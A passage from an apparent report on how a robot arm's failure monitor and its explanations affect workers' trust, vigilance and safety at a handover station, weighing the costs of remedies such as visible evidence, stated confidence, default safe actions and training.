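If a robot's explanation confidently but wrongly names oil as the cause, the worker may wipe an overweight housing and lift it again. Messages changed which cause people blamed in both the healthcare video and LeMasurier's screw-bin experiment, but it is an inference that a worker would then reach into the wrong part of a machine. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which most people who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. A picture could make the error harder to catch, since misleading pictures often persuaded people more than errors in text did. People were more likely to question the AI when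 the picture and the text disagreed.

When a false alarm comes with a specific reason, the worker may make a repair that isn't needed. If the worker spends five minutes changing a gripper pad after each of the 50 or so false alarms per 1,000 handovers, the repairs take about four hours, or a quarter of the working time at one handover a minute.

A wrong reason can also make a true alarm easy to dismiss. The worker looks for oil, finds a dry housing and concludes that nothing is wrong. The earlier calculation for the handover station assumed that a check would confirm 90% of the true alarms, but that requires the robot to name the right cause. The result is much worse if it does so for only a third of them:

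| | Robot always names the right cause | Robot names it a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that the check confirms | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| True alarms that it leaves unconfirmed | 1 | 6 |

The housing may therefore still be unsafe even if the operator doesn't find the named cause. This is also an inference, because the experiments didn't test whether people dismiss a real danger when the stated reason turns out to be wrong.

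The monitor is silent in about 942 of 1,000 handovers, and only one of those fails, so a worker may understandably take silence as a sign of safety and stop watching. Suppose a watchful worker would notice half of the failures that the monitor misses. If the worker stops watching, failures that nobody notices in time double from one in 2,000 handovers to one in 1,000, which is still far fewer than without a monitor. The danger is greater with failures that the monitor can't detect at all, such as the robot letting go too early, because its silence is no evidence that they won't happen.

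A robot that explains problems like oil and excess weight well may give the impression that it would detect any other problem. In the closest measurement, by Holbrook and colleagues, participants became 16% more confident on average when a robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random. That robot spoke, however, and whether a monitor's silence reassures people in the same way is an open question.

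An explanation can draw an operator's attention away from the robot. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), 60 people played a video game while supervising a small robot that drove across a map. They had to press a button whenever it entered certain squares. Half of them were told beforehand that the robot's program was supposed to avoid those squares. In the first two of three rounds, these people concentrated more on their game than the others did, even around the time the robot made an error. The effect had disappeared by the third round, and it never showed up in the participants' trust ratings.

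An explanation can thus draw people's attention away from a robot by reassuring them. Reading a message beside a moving arm could plausibly distract them too, but this experiment didn't test that. Even at the standard's reduced speed, an arm moves half a metre during a two-second glance at a screen, which is another reason to wait until the worker is clear of the arm before showing the cause of the predicted failure.

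### What each remedy costs

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. In dangerous work, another option is to make sure that a wrong explanation can do little harm.

Evidence that the worker can check at a glance has the best experimental support, which comes from the maze experiments. At the workstation, a separate scale could show "16 kg, limit 12 kg" in large figures, so the worker could check the weight without relying on the robot. Each cause would need an extra instrument, however, and some causes, such as a thin film of oil, can't be checked instantly. Designers can also force people to think, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced overreliance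 but also made people reject more correct advice.

Stating uncertainty helps in some experiments but not all. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people became significantly better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones when they saw the AI's confidence or when the AI asked them questions. Text explanations made no significant difference. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a confidence label brought no overall gain.

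Bansal and colleagues also tested a version in which the AI gave arguments for both its first and second choices when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often on uncertain cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. The effect of explanations may also depend on the person. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking and increased it among those who do.

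A stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Bansal and colleagues needed extra examples to correct their model's confidence scores, and a plant that has recorded few sensor faults has few examples to use for this.

None of these experiments tested whether the message "cause unknown" improves what people do, and it could take a lot of technicians' time. If the robot gives it for 38 of its 58 alarms and a technician spends 20 minutes on each, that adds up to nearly 13 hours per 1,000 handovers. The handovers themselves take less than 17 hours, so managers would soon ask for a robot that guesses the cause instead.

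The message becomes acceptable if every alarm leads to the same quick and safe action, whatever the stated reason. The worker pulls both arms out, and the robot lowers the housing onto a stand, then lifts it again with nobody underneath. If it creeps again, someone isolates the power and checks for oil, excess weight and a faulty sensor, whichever cause the robot named. If the steps up to and including the second lift take 30 seconds per alarm, they would take 29 minutes per 1,000 handovers, or about 3% of the working time. The procedure also requires a stand and misses the occasional fault that doesn't show up on the second lift.

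A default first action doesn't depend on how people respond to explanations, because a wrong explanation can't change it. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) makes a related argument about evacuations, citing overtrust as one reason for robots to stay out of people's way instead of leading them. But a default works only if one action is safe for every likely cause, and a surgeon with an instrument inside a patient may not have such an action.

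Training operators with deliberately wrong explanations might help, but none of these studies tested it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people may need to learn when to rely on their own judgement and when on an AI's advice. Participants in the maze studies practised with an AI that made mistakes and learned immediately whether their answers were right, which may partly explain why they caught so many errors later. However, Robinette's participants saw the robot fail and still followed it minutes later.

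Training should therefore include wrong explanations during realistic alarms, not only in a classroom. This training takes time away from production and probably needs repeating. Too many wrong explanations could teach workers to ignore correct ones, so the proportion should be close to what they will see at work.

### Trust that matches reliability

A fluent explanation could raise trust in a robot and leave workers less safe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives a better target, which is people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. To measure this, a plant could show operators 50 correct and 50 incorrect explanations and count how many of each they accept. An operator who accepted all of them and one who accepted none would both be right half the time, although their trust ratings would be far apart. Explanations help only if they increase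 the difference between the number of correct and incorrect ones people accept.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes two ways trust can fail to match reliability. Some people trust a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60% or 90% of the time. Others see it grasp reliably and assume that it will also hand objects over safely. According to the paper, the robot's design should make such differences visible.

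At the handover station, even a single monitor's outputs call for different levels of trust. The monitor is nearly always right when it raises no alarm, but most of its alarms are false, and the causes it gives are correct even less often than the alarms. The right response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An operator has good reason to pull both arms out even if the alarm is doubtful, but a doubtful cause needs to be checked before anyone acts on it by restarting the robot.
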